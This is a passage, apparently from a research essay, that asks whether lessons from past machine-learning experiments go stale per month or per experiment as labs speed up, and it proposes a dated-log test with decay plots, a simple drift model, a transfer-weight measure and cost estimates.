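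The agents' choices of experiment were weaker still. An agent's top-ranked experiment was also the top choice of a panel of AI auditors in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote down first matched the panel's choice about as often, and agents tended to write obvious experiments first. The top-ranked experiment passed its threshold 47% of the time and the last-ranked 29%, so the agents were partly ranking by likelihood of success. Old experience seems to help them predict what will work more than it helps them judge what is worth knowing. This second conclusion is less secure because models judged the value of every experiment, with no human comparison.

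Kanke tested how much judgement the models brought to new papers and did not let them learn from the results. Wen, Si and colleagues tested only one jump forward in time, and Tong and colleagues covered about a year. None of the three traced how accuracy falls as a lesson ages or varied how quickly outcomes arrived.

### A direct test on dated experiment logs

A laboratory with a dated log of its experiments could measure the decay itself. *Drift Happens* is a useful template. *Drift Happens* (2026) divides data into slices of time, trains a model on data up to one slice and tests it on later ones. It also holds back some data from the training period, and the score on those data is the reference from which any later decline is measured. For research heuristics, the procedure would be:

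1. Record every experiment with its date, its full starting recipe, the change and the result, including failures.
2. Divide the log into successive windows with the same number of outcomes in each.
3. Train a predictor on one window and test it on held-back outcomes from that window and on every later window.
4. Subtract the score of the same predictor without any records, so that only what it learned from the log remains.
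5. Plot the remaining advantage twice, against the months that have passed and against the outcomes that have passed.

The log has to include a change in the rate of experiments. If the laboratory always ran 50 experiments a month, the two plots would have the same shape, and nobody could tell whether lessons become outdated with each month or with each outcome. A company whose experiments multiplied when its researchers adopted coding agents would have suitable data.

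Suppose that at 50 outcomes a month a predictor loses half its advantage in 12 months, or 600 outcomes. The company then runs 300 experiments a month. The hypotheses predict different times for the same loss:

| What ends the usefulness of old lessons | Months to lose half | Outcomes to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own experiments | 2 | 600 |
| Outside events at an unchanged pace | 12 | 3,600 |
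| Both, in equal parts at the start | 3.4 | 1,030 |
| Its own experiments, each now three times as likely to change the rules | 0.7 | 200 |
| Nothing, because lessons keep their value | no loss | no loss |

The rescaling argument predicts the first row. If it is right, curves from the slow and fast periods match when plotted against outcomes, and acceleration leaves the laboratory's taste as good as before. If outside events cause the decay, the curves match when plotted against months, and the laboratory gets six times as many outcomes from each regime. The fourth row, where a lesson lasts for fewer outcomes than before, is the worrying result.

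Researchers could use the same log to estimate the two unknowns in the model of internal and external drift. In that model, old lessons fail at a monthly rate of *u* + *ef*, where *f* is the number of experiments a month, so plotting the decay rate against *f* gives a line with slope *e* and intercept *u*. Measurements at two values of *f* are enough to draw the line. A third would show whether it bends upwards, as it should if better taste makes each experiment more disruptive.

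To measure the transfer weight, *w*, the laboratory gives a predictor 300 old outcomes, notes its accuracy on current experiments, and finds how many current outcomes produce the same accuracy. If 60 are enough, *w* is 60/300, or 0.2. Repeating this with outcomes from older windows shows how *w* falls with age.

Tests of how well lessons carry over may find no decay. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) took a predictor of how molecules behave that was trained on data up to 2020 and tested it on each year from 2021 to 2024. Its score for telling active molecules from inactive ones stayed between 0.82 and 0.85. But a molecule's properties do not change when chemists adopt it, so a predictor has an advantage in chemistry that it would lack in AI research.

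A language model used as the predictor could spoil the test if its training data includes the later results, so that data has to end before the first window. The log also contains only the experiments that researchers chose to run, and the mix changes with their taste. Accuracy might therefore fall because the experiments got harder rather than because earlier lessons stopped applying.

The windows also need to be large. With 71 test changes, the 95% interval for one of the ranking improvements in Wang and colleagues' paper ran from 0.02 to 0.28. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 480 test outcomes in each window. The NanoGPT speedrun is far too small for this, with 58 records and no failures.

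A laboratory could avoid much of the trouble by running the same 50 changes each month on its current recipe. With the list fixed, any difference in the results from month to month comes from the recipe or from random noise, which repeated runs can estimate. Wang and colleagues' experiments typically used about 42 chip-hours each, so 50 would take about 2,100 chip-hours a month, or roughly $6,300 at $3 per chip-hour.
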